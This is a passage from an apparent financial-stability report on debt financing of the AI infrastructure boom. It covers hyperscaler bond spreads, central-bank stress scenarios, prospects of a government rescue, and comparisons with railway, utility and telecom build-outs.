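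By November, heavy bond sales had clearly raised the hyperscalers' borrowing costs. Lagarde (2026), the president of the ECB, told members of the European Parliament that the sales had raised these costs in both dollars and euros. The sales had small, temporary effects on other companies' bonds and no significant effect on government borrowing costs.

The ECB also found that spreads on hyperscalers' bonds had widened relative to those of other companies with the same credit rating, especially on bonds far from maturity. *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the central bank thinks this may mean investors consider the ratings too generous. Investors have some reason for suspicion, since Mark Habib of the rating agency S&P said in October that hyperscalers may carry more AI-related debt exposure than public information shows (EconoTimes, *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers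 May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible*, 2026).

But the supply of bonds could explain much of the widening, even if investors have no doubts about repayment. Colliander reports that hyperscalers now account for almost 8% of investment-grade euro bonds with more than ten years left to run. Many funds limit how much they hold of any one company or industry, so they ask for a higher yield before buying more. If supply is the main cause, spreads should narrow when the companies borrow less, but they should stay wide if investors doubt the ratings, because the promises that caused those doubts will remain.

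Investors in Oracle's debt were worried earlier. A credit default swap works like insurance against a borrower's default, and its yearly price is closely related to the credit spread. Insuring Oracle's debt for five years cost about 0.36% a year in June 2025 and about 1.28% in early December. If lenders would lose 60% in a default, the December price would cover the expected losses from a default probability of about 2.1% a year, or 10% over five years. Investors almost certainly thought default was less likely than that, because part of the price compensates them for uncertainty.

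S&P downgraded Oracle in July 2026, months after this rise, so investors reacted before the rating agency did. That gives some support to the ECB's reading of the wider spreads at other hyperscalers. However, investors had much more reason to doubt Oracle, because cash from its operations covered much less of its spending.

### The November sell-off

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that investors worried about how companies would finance AI, what the spending would earn, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. An index of chipmakers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

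The overall bond market hardly moved. Brill's figure of under 0.8 points dates from the end of the month. According to Fan, the Federal Reserve's November report described corporate bond spreads as still below their long-run median, little changed for investment-grade companies and slightly higher for riskier ones. The Bank of England likewise found that swings in expectations about AI companies' earnings had caused little spillover between markets.

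Much of this calm comes from how large shareholders' stakes are relative to debt. Suppose a company has assets worth 100 and owes 10, so its shares are worth 90. If the shares lose a quarter of their value, the assets are still worth 77.5, almost eight times the debt. If the company owed 80, the same fall in its assets would wipe out the shareholders and leave lenders 2.5 short. A fall in share prices can therefore leave Alphabet's lenders almost as safe as before while putting a neocloud's lenders in danger.

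The average spread also covers many companies outside AI, such as banks, drugmakers and railways, so it could stay low even if investors became much warier of AI debt. The ECB's comparison of companies with the same rating is better evidence about AI, and it found some widening in spreads.

Investors who borrow to buy AI assets can get into trouble long before the AI companies do. Colliander reports that the American hedge fund Situational Awareness nearly collapsed in July 2026 when its leveraged bets on AI went wrong, and that the assets it managed fell from about $45 billion to $10 billion. A fund in that position may have to sell whatever it can, which lowers the value of other investors' holdings.

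### Can lenders set the pace?

Brill, who heads North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, argues that the speed of AI construction "depends, in part, on debt markets remaining receptive to this supply." Invesco may hold some of the bonds he discusses. He also writes that he is keeping money in reserve because he expects the bonds to become cheaper.

He gives two reasons to expect lenders to remain willing to lend. First, hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have grown by $323 billion. Second, those earnings could grow by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, which would more than double them. This measure of earnings leaves out the fast-growing cost of replacing chips as they wear out or become obsolete, so the comparison makes the companies' finances look stronger than they are.

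Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach about minus $200 billion in 2027 and to turn positive again by 2029, which implies that they will need lenders for some time. The forecast also gives a rough limit on how much of their spending lenders could stop. If nobody lent to them in 2027, and they neither sold shares nor used their savings, they would have to cut about $200 billion. Ma reports that analysts expected five of them to spend $700 billion in 2026, and their 2027 budgets will probably be larger. More than two-thirds of the spending could therefore continue.

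Higher interest rates alone would slow these companies very little. Amazon raised about $99 billion from bonds in 2026, including foreign-currency bonds. An extra half percentage point of interest on that debt would cost about $500 million a year, or roughly 0.2% of its planned capex for 2026.

Lenders have more influence over weaker borrowers, and loan terms are the best evidence that they are using it. Brill says credit investors increasingly want faster repayment, completed projects, stronger leases and more protection for their collateral. In the earlier example, a neocloud with a five-year, $10 billion loan at 7% paid $2.44 billion a year out of cash earnings of $3.0 billion. If its lenders wanted their money back in four years, the payments would rise to $2.95 billion a year, almost everything the chips earn. To keep the payments at $2.44 billion, the neocloud could borrow only about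 $8.3 billion, and would have to find the other $1.7 billion itself or buy fewer chips.

Lenders' preference for completed projects moves the risk of delays to whoever pays for construction. A hyperscaler can pay for a building until it is ready and then borrow against it, but a small developer usually can't. The preference could therefore stop some of the small developer's projects without changing a hyperscaler's plans.

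In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl, the firm that had backed Hyperion, would not fund a $10 billion data centre in Michigan that Oracle planned to use for OpenAI. The newspaper also reported that lenders had pushed for stricter terms because of Oracle's growing debt. Oracle replied that the project's developer had chosen a different investor and that talks were on schedule. Blue Owl's decision didn't end the project, though it may have changed who paid for it and on what terms.

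AI debt issuance fell between June and September 2026, which also fits Brill's argument. But borrowers may have raised their money early, and they still borrowed far more in 2026 than in earlier years. So far, there is fairly good evidence that lenders are changing deals, but only weak evidence that they are slowing AI as a whole.

### What central banks have estimated

The most complete official loss estimate covers private credit in general. *Stress in global private credit markets and its implications for euro area* (Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues, 2026), a study by ECB economists, simulates a severe shock in three stages. In the first, 10% of private loans default and lenders lose half of what they are owed on them; for software companies, the figures are 30% and 80%. In the second, the same software losses spread to riskier bonds and bank-arranged loans. In the third, share prices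 fall by 30% and high-yield bonds by 25%.

The expected-loss formula implies that ordinary private loans lose 5% of their value and software loans lose 24%. A lender earning the 6.2-point spread on AI-related loans would take about ten months to earn back a 5% loss and almost four years to earn back a 24% loss, not counting its own costs.

Even so, the simulated losses to the financial system are modest. Euro-area banks lose at most 1.3% of their equity over all three stages, partly because they hold little private credit and partly because private-credit funds must repay banks before paying their own investors. Insurers have about 2.3% of their assets in private credit. If all of those loans lost value at the same rate as the software loans, insurers would lose about 0.55% of their assets.

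The largest losses by far come from falling share and bond prices in the third stage. Pension funds lose most relative to their size, mainly because they own so many shares. A crash in AI shares would hurt them in much the same way even if no AI company had borrowed. This suggests that, by spring 2026, the growth of private credit had added relatively little to the danger for European savers. Cera and colleagues warned that this could change if private credit became an important source of funding for data centres.

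The software shock was also linked to AI, because investors worried that AI had become capable enough that it might take software companies' customers. Lenders to those companies could lose money if AI succeeds, while lenders to data centres could lose money if it disappoints. A fund with both kinds of loan has some protection against either outcome, though a general recession could damage both.

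*The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), the ECB's November analysis, counted more than $4 trillion of commitments that did not appear on the balance sheets of eight companies, including Nvidia and Anthropic, Lichtenberg reports. That figure estimates promised payments and doesn't predict losses. In the downside case, AI earnings would disappoint and the companies would gradually have to recognise the full debt behind the construction. Their leverage would rise and their credit ratings would worsen.

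Much of this debt will reach the balance sheet even if AI does well, because American accounting rules require a company to record a lease once it starts using the building or chips. If earnings disappoint, the debt will be larger relative to them. For example, a company that owes 100 and earns 100 a year would owe 250 after recording another 150 of leases. If its earnings had also grown to 250, its debt would still equal one year's earnings. If they had stayed at 100, its debt would equal two and a half years' earnings, and a rating agency would probably lower its rating.

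Lichtenberg compares this with Citigroup's announcement in December 2007 that it would bring $49 billion of assets onto its balance sheet from off-balance-sheet vehicles it had set up. Citigroup acted to prevent downgrades and a fire sale. AI companies should have more time, because their leases will begin over several years and they already disclose most of them in their filings.

The Bank of England is running the most detailed exercise. More than 40 firms are taking part, according to Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026). The firms have to work out how they would respond to a deep global recession, and the central bank will then study how their responses affect one another. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) sets out the assumptions:

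| Measure | Assumption |
|---|---|
| British economic output | Falls by 4% |
| British inflation | Peaks at 7% |
| Bank of England interest rate | Peaks at 7% |
| Revenue of British technology companies | Falls by 20% over two years |
| Share prices of British technology companies | Fall by 50% over two years |
| Spreads on high-yield dollar and sterling bonds | Peak at about 12 percentage points |
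| Total interest cost of high-yield sterling borrowing | About 18% |

These are inputs to the exercise. The Bank of England expects to publish its overall findings in early 2027, so nobody can yet say how large the losses would be.

The assumptions would still ruin many indebted AI companies. If the neocloud in the earlier example had to refinance $10 billion over five years at 18%, its yearly payments would be $3.2 billion, more than the $3.0 billion its chips earn. If its earnings also fell by 20%, they would cover only three-quarters of the payments. The scenario places many of these refinancings in its third year, when share prices have begun to recover but interest rates are still high. Lenders also discover in the scenario that some borrowers have pledged the same assets twice.

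The recession in the Bank of England's scenario starts with a geopolitical shock that raises energy prices and makes computer components scarce, which slows the development of new models. Weaker demand would lower rents for chips that are already running, but scarcity might support them. The exercise doesn't test a simple glut of AI capacity, in which companies would have more chips than they could rent out. Lenders who relied on chips as collateral could lose more in such a glut than in the Bank's scenario.

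Ma reports that in January 2026 Federal Reserve staff called vulnerabilities from business debt "moderate" and share valuations "elevated", a more serious label. They did not estimate losses. They reasoned that most technology companies owed little and could afford to borrow more. That was sensible given the companies' accounts at the time, but most of the year's borrowing came later. According to Fan, the people the Federal Reserve surveyed for its November report mentioned AI more often than any other risk.

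### Would governments rescue AI companies?

Lenders may take more risk if they expect a government to repay them. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, raised the possibility of government support at a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November 2025. She said the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help pay for chips, and that a government guarantee, which she called a "backstop", would make borrowing cheaper and let OpenAI borrow more against each chip.

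She withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the United States had at least five major developers of frontier models, so if one failed, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions.

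OpenAI still wanted some kinds of public support. Altman said it had discussed loan guarantees for building chip factories in the United States. In an October letter to the White House, OpenAI had asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and to offer grants, loans or loan guarantees to manufacturers of equipment such as electrical transformers.

The government did lend to part of the AI supply chain soon afterwards. On 18 November 2025, the Department of Energy announced a $1 billion loan to Constellation Energy to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had agreed to buy the reactor's power for 20 years. If the project failed, the public could lose money that private lenders would otherwise have risked. The loan shows that a government can take on some of the risk without rescuing a developer, though it falls far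 short of a promise to repay OpenAI's lenders.

Lenders charge less when they expect a government rescue, even if the rescue never happens. In the earlier example, lenders needed 2 points of spread to cover their expected losses. If they thought there was an even chance that the government would cover any loss, they would need only 1 point. On $10 billion of debt, that would save the borrower about $100 million a year and encourage it to borrow more. Lenders would also have less reason to monitor the developer, as with Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus.

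Lenders may be safer making the same mistake as everyone else, because a government can let one neocloud fail without much trouble but is more likely to step in if dozens fail at once and threaten insurers and banks. A lender that expects this has less reason to avoid borrowers that depend on the same few AI companies.

The ECB found that spreads on hyperscalers' bonds had risen relative to those of other companies with the same rating. This is some evidence that investors aren't counting on a rescue, because confidence in one should make hyperscalers' spreads lower than those of the other companies. The finding is weaker evidence about private loans to neoclouds or to the companies that build for OpenAI, where a rescue would matter more.

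Governments also have less money available than they did before earlier crises. The Bank of England warns that rising public debt leaves governments less able to respond to shocks, and its scenario assumes that they can afford few large new measures. Yields on government bonds in several advanced economies are close to their highest in two decades. The ECB says cuts to government deficits are overdue.

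Central banks can act without a vote on spending. In March 2020, the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy corporate bonds, and spreads fell quickly. A similar programme could help hyperscalers refinance without singling out AI companies. But it would be much harder to justify when inflation is high, and major central banks were raising interest rates in late 2026.

The physical assets also weaken the case for a rescue, because if a developer fails, another company can rent or buy its data centres and chips for less. The government could pay to keep an important military or public service running under a new owner, while shareholders and lenders took their losses. The strongest reason to save lenders would be a danger to the banks. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of AI-related exposure, EconoTimes reports, but the ECB's simulation suggests that European banks, at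 least, could absorb severe losses on private credit without help.

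## What earlier build-outs show

Investors have financed enormous new networks several times since the 1840s, and many lost money even though the technology worked. How they financed the networks affected who lost money, how suddenly, and how far the trouble spread. British railways relied on shares, American railroads on bonds, American electricity on layers of indebted holding companies, and telecoms on bonds and loans from suppliers.

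### Britain's railways in the 1840s

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843 and about 6,000 by 1850. In 1846 alone, Parliament authorised about 4,500 miles of new line, nearly twice the length of the lines then open. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at nearly 7% of national income.

The companies raised most of this money by selling shares, since Parliament generally let them borrow no more than a third of their share capital. Buyers put down a deposit, often 5% or 10% of the price, and promised to pay the rest in instalments when the company called for it.

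Suppose an investor paid a £2 deposit on a £20 railway share and still owed £18. If a fully paid share rose to £22, the investor's stake would double to £4. If it fell to £18, the stake would be worth nothing. If it fell to £10, the investor would have lost the deposit and still owe £18 for a share worth £10. The economic historian Gareth Campbell argues in *Deriving the Railway Mania* (2013) that partly paid shares let people make highly leveraged bets and so allowed promoters to launch many railways at once.

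Railway shares roughly doubled in price between early 1843 and the summer of 1845. The Bank of England then raised its interest rate, and companies started calling for instalments on their shares. Investors who had signed up for several railways had to sell some shares to pay for the others, which pushed prices down further. The calls were heaviest in 1847, when a poor harvest forced Britain to import grain and a financial crisis drove the Bank's rate to 8%. By 1850, railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value.

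Railway shareholders took most of the losses. Few companies collapsed, because they owed relatively little and could abandon lines they hadn't started. The companies never built about a third of the mileage Parliament had authorised. Most lines that opened stayed open, but earned modest returns because construction had cost too much and rival routes divided the traffic.

Railway companies funded the mania by selling shares, as historians often say, but their shareholders owed fixed sums that they had to pay on demand, much like borrowers. Private-equity and private-credit funds raise money similarly today. Investors promise a sum, and the fund calls for it as it makes deals.

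### American railroads, 1873 and 1893

According to Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, bonds paid for more than three-quarters of the American railroad construction boom after the Civil War, because the stock market was still small. The network doubled from 35,000 miles in 1865 to 70,000 in 1872. Spending peaked soon afterwards at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of GDP. The interest on the bonds was fixed, so many railroads went bankrupt when their revenue fell.

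The best-known failure began with the Northern Pacific, a planned line from Lake Superior to Puget Sound. Jay Cooke, the country's most prominent banker, had promised to raise $100 million for it. But the Franco-Prussian War had disrupted European markets, where American railroads sold many of their bonds, and investors could see that the industry was in trouble, with barely 100 of the 350 railroad companies paying dividends by the autumn of 1872. Cooke had raised only $14 million by the start of 1873, so he lent the railroad money from his own bank, whose depositors could withdraw their deposits at any time.

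On 18 September 1873, the big New York banks refused to keep lending to Jay Cooke, and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading for ten days. Within two years, a third of American railroad bonds were no longer paying interest, and construction of new lines had almost stopped.

Ahamed compares Cooke's use of deposits with the trouble at private-credit funds today. The comparison fits funds that let investors withdraw their money, and some of these funds now limit withdrawals. It fits most private-credit funds poorly, because they lock up investors' money for several years.

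The Northern Pacific's lenders exchanged their bonds for preferred shares in 1875, which freed the company from most of its interest payments. It finished the line in 1883. It had borrowed heavily again by 1893, when another panic struck and it failed a second time. By the middle of 1894, court-appointed receivers were running railroads with about a quarter of the country's mileage. J. P. Morgan and other bankers then reorganised many of these companies by cutting their fixed interest payments and replacing some of the lenders' bonds with shares.

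The trains kept running through both crises. The crash of 1873 slowed the railroads' growth but didn't stop it, and by 1890 the network had more than 160,000 miles of track. The people who paid for the early lines often didn't share in the benefits.

### Samuel Insull's electricity companies

Samuel Insull built Chicago's electricity company into one of the largest in the world, then used holding companies to buy utilities in more than 30 states. A holding company owns shares in other companies and may produce nothing itself. Insull's holding companies owned shares in one another, and several borrowed money.

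Suppose a power company is worth 100 and owes 60, which leaves 40 for its owner. The owner is a holding company that has borrowed 24 against that stake, so its own shares are worth 16. A second holding company owns those shares and has borrowed 10 against them.

| | Stake before | Debt | Left for owners | Left if the power company falls to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | 100 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
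| First holding company | 40 | 24 | 16 | 6 |
| Second holding company | 16 | 10 | 6 | 0, and its lenders lose 4 |

The people at the top control a business worth 100 with a stake of only 6. If the power company's value falls by 10%, they lose their whole stake and their lenders lose 4, while the power company's own lenders lose nothing.

Insull's system collapsed in much this way. In 1930 he bought out a rival investor for about $56 million, much of it borrowed from banks in Chicago and New York, and his holding companies pledged shares as collateral. As share prices fell, the banks asked for more collateral until the holding companies had nothing left to pledge. In April 1932, lenders refused to extend the loans, and the main holding companies went into receivership. Hundreds of thousands of small investors, many of them customers of the utilities, had bought the companies' shares and bonds.

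Demand for electricity held up well by the standards of the Depression. American utilities produced about 14% less power in 1932 than in 1929, but by 1935 they were producing more than ever. Insull's Chicago power company stayed in business. Congress responded in 1935 with a law that forced utility groups to remove most of their layers of holding companies.

AI finance uncomfortably resembles this episode. An insurer may invest in a private-credit fund that has borrowed from a bank to lend to an SPV, which depends on payments from a neocloud. Each lender may consider its own loan moderate, but together the layers of debt can leave very little equity beneath them.

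### Telecoms, 1996–2002

Congress opened America's local telephone markets to competition in 1996, just as the public was starting to use the internet. Telecoms companies raised their yearly capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. Much of the money came from bonds, and telecoms companies' share of new American high-yield bonds rose from about 15% in 1997 to nearly half in 2000.

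Equipment makers lent money too. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to WinStar, a young wireless company, which used the loans to buy Lucent equipment. In April 2001 Lucent refused to lend any more, and WinStar went bankrupt owing Lucent about $700 million. A rival bought most of WinStar's assets for $42.5 million.

Thoelcke (2026), in *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom*, describes how the telecom boom ended. Telecom companies had built far more capacity than customers would pay for, so they cut prices to fill their lines. Their revenue fell below the interest they owed, they defaulted, and orders for new equipment collapsed. In 2002, customers were using only about 2.7% of US fibre.

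WorldCom failed in July 2002 with about $41 billion of debt, after an accounting fraud had hidden how badly it was doing. Most of its bondholders recovered about 36 cents on the dollar. Global Crossing had spent well over $10 billion on a worldwide network, and after its bankruptcy a new investor paid $250 million for about 61.5% of the company.

Suppliers' shareholders lost heavily even when the supplier survived. Thoelcke reports that shares in Cisco, which made networking equipment, fell by 75.8% between the start of 2000 and the end of 2002, while shares in Corning, which made fibre, fell by 91.8%.

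An article from the Richmond Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, notes that demand for fibre eventually caught up with supply, so the investment did not go to waste. This did little to help the original lenders, who had already sold or written off their claims by then.

### The four episodes beside AI

| Build-out | Scale | Main funding | What set off the downturn | Who lost most | What became of the assets |
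|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Nearly 7% of national income in 1847 | Partly paid shares | Calls for instalments and costlier credit | Shareholders | Most lines stayed open and earned modest returns |
| US railroads, to 1873 and 1893 | 2.4% of GDP a year, 1865–1890 | Bonds | Investors stopped buying bonds, and banks failed | Bondholders and shareholders | Trains kept running, and the network more than doubled after 1873 |
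| US electricity, to 1932 | 1.1% of GDP a year, 1905–1925 | Utilities' bonds and shares, then holding-company debt | Falling share prices and loans that banks wouldn't extend | Investors in holding companies | Output passed its old peak by 1935 |
| Telecoms, 1996–2002 | 0.8% of GDP a year, 1996–2003 | Bonds, bank loans and supplier loans | Falling prices for capacity | Bondholders, shareholders and suppliers | New owners bought fibre cheaply, and demand caught up later |
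| AI, 2025–2032 | 3.6% of GDP a year, projected | Operating cash flow, with a growing share of debt | No general bust so far | Not yet known | Buildings and power connections may last for decades, but chips won't |

The figures for American build-outs are yearly averages from Van Nieuwerburgh, so they hide the peaks. Railroad spending, for example, averaged 2.4% but briefly reached almost twice that. The British figure is for the peak year, so an average would be lower. The electricity figure covers a period that ended before Insull's borrowing peaked.

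The AI figure is a projection. In March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh put the build-out at 2.8% of GDP a year, and by September had raised this to 3.63%, or about $10.3 trillion in total, partly by including early spending on projects due to finish after 2032. Companies may never build many of these projects, just as British railway companies abandoned many of theirs. At either figure, AI spending would be a larger share of GDP than any earlier American build-out in the table.

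### Does credit make a bust worse?

Four famous cases are too few to separate the effect of debt from everything else that was happening in 1873 or 1932. *Leveraged bubbles* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2015) uses a much larger sample, covering share and house prices in 17 countries over about 140 years.

They count a boom as a bubble if prices, after inflation, rise well above their long-run trend and then fall by more than 15% within three years. They then divide bubbles into those that came with above-average growth in bank lending and those that didn't. Finally, they compare what happened to output per person in the recessions that followed. Their method, called local projection, makes a separate estimate for each year after the economy's peak:

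change in output after h years = normal path + effect of the type of bubble + effect of other conditions

Here h runs from one to five years. Estimating each year separately allows a bubble's effect to start small and grow, or the reverse. The "normal path" is what happens in a recession with no bubble before it. According to the World Economic Forum's *What are the economic costs of asset price bubbles?* (2015), a summary of the research based on 140 recessions, the economy on that path shrinks in the first year and regains its previous peak in the second.

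Equitable Growth's *Debt, equity, and differences among financial bubbles* reports that recessions after share-price bubbles are no worse than ordinary ones unless credit has grown quickly. When it has, the recession is deeper and the recovery slower. Housing bubbles with rapid credit growth do the most harm. Rapid credit growth also makes a banking crisis during the recession more likely.

This is the best statistical evidence that debt makes the end of a boom more damaging, but it has two limits when applied to AI. First, banks tend to lend most when people are already too optimistic, so some of the extra damage may come from the optimism and not from the loans. Second, Jordà and colleagues measure bank lending across a whole economy, and American business debt has been falling relative to GDP even as AI companies have borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars. By this measure, a crash in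 AI shares might belong with the milder bubbles.

That classification could be too reassuring. Much of the lending for data centres comes from bondholders, insurers and private-credit funds, which barely existed in their present form for most of the 140 years. A measure of bank loans would miss most of this lending, along with the trillions of dollars of leases and guarantees that don't count as debt.

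The ECB compared the shift to debt with both the dot-com and the subprime bubbles, according to Lichtenberg. Its economists saw several similarities to 2008, including borrowing outside the banks and loans that outlast the assets they paid for. But subprime was a housing bubble with rapid credit growth, which *Leveraged bubbles* classes as the most harmful kind. Millions of households had borrowed against their homes and cut their spending when prices fell. Few households have borrowed to buy data centres, so an AI bust would be unlikely to reduce spending in the same way. It could still reduce spending by making shareholders poorer.

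### Is AI investment unusually large?

In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues compared the AI boom with six earlier ones and found it fairly small. Spending on data centres and on factories for computing equipment had reached about 1% of American GDP by mid-2025. That was similar to the shale-oil boom of the 2010s and half the size of the rise in technology investment in the 1990s. Relative to their economies, Japan's commercial-property boom in the 1980s and Australia's mining boom in the 2000s were more than five times as large as the AI boom.

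Economic growth was on average more than one percentage point slower in the year after the earlier booms than during them. There was little sign of faster growth over the five years after a boom, even when it had involved a new technology.

An average of six booms is a rough guide. Some slowdown is also almost inevitable when investment falls, because investment is part of GDP. If AI investment were 2.5% of GDP and fell by 40% in a year, GDP would be 1% lower, even without defaults or a fall in share prices. The effect on American output would be somewhat smaller, because the United States imports many of the chips and servers.

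The slowdown was largest after the dot-com boom, although that boom was small relative to GDP. This doesn't quite match the prediction in Rungcharoenkitkul's model that larger booms end in deeper busts, though the model concerns losses within the industry, not growth across the whole economy. The slowdown is consistent with the finding that share-price bubbles without much credit do little harm, because growth can slow sharply while the recession stays mild. American growth fell from an average of about 4% a year from 1994 to 2000 to about 1% in 2001, but output barely shrank.

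The ranking by Aldasoro and colleagues uses data from 2025 and is now out of date. According to Fan, the Federal Reserve said in November 2026 that the pace of investment may soon exceed that of the 1990s telecoms cycle.

Whether AI investment has already overtaken the 1990s boom depends on what that boom includes. Van Nieuwerburgh's 0.8% covers telecoms and fibre, and AI investment is now well above that. Aldasoro and colleagues also count the computers and software that ordinary companies bought, which makes the 1990s boom look much larger. They point out that technology's customers did almost all of the investing then, while technology companies are doing it now. A bust would therefore hit fewer companies directly, but those companies would have far more at stake.

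In June 2026 the BIS was more pessimistic than its economists had been in January. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* reports that the BIS sees the booms in canals, railroads and the internet as having ended in falling investment and "economy-wide recessions". The BIS was particularly concerned about engineering firms, data-centre developers and suppliers, which have borrowed to expand and would struggle to repay if the hyperscalers cut their orders. Lucent and its competitors were in a similar position in 2001.

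### Chips, profits and customers

Chips lose their value much faster than track or fibre, which is the most important physical difference between AI and the earlier booms. Much of the equipment from the wireless and internet build-outs still runs today, as George Calhoun, a finance professor at Stevens Institute of Technology, told Fortune (2025). Some owners of fibre had to wait ten years for demand to recover. If AI lenders had to wait that long, any chips they held as collateral would be nearly worthless.

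Short-lived chips could also make a bust shorter. If chips last five years and their ages are evenly spread, a fifth of them are retired each year. Suppose companies own 140 chips for every 100 that customers need. If they stopped buying, they would have 112 after one year and 84 after two, so the glut would become a shortage. Unused fibre stayed in the ground and held down prices for much longer. A quick recovery would help data-centre owners who survived the bust, but those with loans due in the first year might fail before it came.

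The largest borrowers today are also much stronger financially than most telecoms companies were. Analysts usually measure leverage as debt divided by yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Quartz (2026) reports that some hyperscalers would be at only 0.4 to 0.7 even after billions of dollars of new borrowing, compared with nearly 3 for the average investment-grade American company. Haver Analytics' *This Isn't 1999* (2026) also argues that the comparison with the 1990s fails on the most important point, who holds the debt.

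This is a good reason to expect that Alphabet and Meta would survive a bust. Thoelcke expects their share prices to fall painfully but thinks their operating cash flow could cover a shortfall in demand. But WorldCom had an investment-grade rating until about ten weeks before it went bankrupt, although fraud accounted for much of its apparent strength. AT&T's case is more relevant to an honest company. It had a very profitable long-distance telephone business when it borrowed to buy cable networks in the late 1990s. Long-distance prices then fell, and AT&T broke itself up to reduce its debt. A hyperscaler could have the same problem if AI damaged the older business that supports its borrowing, such as search advertising.

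The smaller borrowers look more like the telecoms companies. Thoelcke puts CoreWeave's liabilities at $87 billion and its equity at $4 billion. Not all the liabilities are loans, since they can include money customers paid in advance, but a 5% fall in the recorded value of its assets would still eliminate its equity.

Oracle falls in between. Its long-term debt was $117.7 billion at the end of August 2026, and its quarterly interest bill had risen by 55% to $1.4 billion. In that quarter it spent $28.5 billion on capex and had free cash flow of minus $5.4 billion, so cash from operations covered about four-fifths of the spending. Eufinger and Sakasai had projected about half for the year, though early customer payments can raise the figure for a single quarter.

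Demand for AI computing is much stronger than demand for fibre was in 2002, when nearly all fibre lay unused. Customers kept renting even old chips, at least until signs of excess supply appeared in late 2026. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $75.2 billion in a single quarter as evidence that the boom is more than fantasy.

Nvidia's revenue shows that companies are building AI infrastructure, but it is weaker evidence that users will pay enough to cover the cost. Equipment makers also reported excellent sales in 1999, partly to customers they had lent money to. Income from cloud customers is better evidence, though some of those customers are developers spending their investors' money. Strong demand also isn't enough on its own. Insull's holding companies collapsed even though people kept buying electricity, because the companies had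 too much debt to withstand even a moderate fall in value.

### The busts that people remember

Looking only at famous manias makes booms seem more likely to end badly than they are, because booms that end well rarely become famous. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the interstate highways cost about 1.6% of American GDP a year between 1956 and 1973, twice the figure for telecoms, but their construction didn't end in a crash. Fuel taxes paid for most of the roads, which didn't have to earn a profit. The cloud-computing centres that Amazon, Microsoft and Google built in the 2010s are a closer comparison to AI. The companies paid for them mostly from profits, and customers filled them.

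A fairer test takes every boom and counts how many ended in a crash. Wang and Chen cite research by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, who found 40 cases since the 1920s in which an American industry's shares at least doubled within two years. In 21 of them, the shares fell by 40% or more within the next two years. A steep rise made a crash much more likely, but it didn't lead to poor returns on average, because some industries kept rising.

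A boom funded by shares can end just as badly for its investors. The Nasdaq fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and many of the internet companies that disappeared had almost no debt but had spent their shareholders' money. British bicycle makers sold huge numbers of shares in 1896, which lost most of their value by the end of 1898. The bicycle crash had little effect on the wider economy, as *Leveraged bubbles* would predict for a boom funded with little credit.

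### What debt changed

Overbuilding doesn't seem to depend on debt. Investors built too many railways with shares in Britain in the 1840s and with bonds in America in the 1870s, and in both cases they were competing to serve the same routes. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, companies in a race over-invest even when none of them borrows.

Debt clearly affected how the failures happened. Cooke's bank, Insull's holding companies and WinStar all failed when a lender refused to provide or extend a loan. A company funded by shares can run out of money too, but it usually has longer to shrink, as the British railways did when they abandoned lines. When a debt-funded company fails depends partly on lenders' willingness to lend, which events far from the industry can change, as the Franco-Prussian War helped to do in 1873.

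Debt also spread the losses to people who hadn't meant to bet on the new technology. The clearest example is Cooke's depositors, who didn't realize that much of their money was in a railroad. The damage was worst when the lender depended on money that could be withdrawn quickly. Some of the damage also came from weaknesses in the financial system. The United States had no central bank in 1873, and the Federal Reserve let thousands of banks fail in the early 1930s. A similar default today would probably do less harm to banks.

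These failures are a reason to worry more about particular borrowers than about the total amount of AI debt. A hyperscaler with long-dated bonds and a large income from other businesses is closer to a British railway company, whose owners absorbed the losses. Cooke and Insull are closer parallels for a neocloud that must refinance the debt on its chips, or for a fund that has borrowed to lend to one.

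Bankruptcy rarely took useful equipment out of service. Receivers kept trains running, power stations kept generating, and new owners put unused fibre into service. If AI companies defaulted, lenders would have the same reason to keep the chips running, since renting them out at a low price would earn more than leaving them idle. A wave of defaults could therefore stop new construction while leaving most existing computing capacity available, at lower prices, to developers who could still pay.

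## Do indebted companies take less care?

A company can keep its equipment running, as bankrupt railroads did, and still spend less on protecting people from it. In other industries, companies with more debt usually have somewhat more injuries and product recalls, and the link is strongest when they are also short of cash. There is much less evidence from AI. Several developers with little debt have rushed their safety work, so borrowing is at most one of several causes of rushed work.

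### Injuries at work

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched government injury records for about 25,000 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by about 22% of its assets, injuries were 5.6% higher the following year. At a workplace with 1,000 employees, that would mean roughly two injuries a year in addition to the usual 41.

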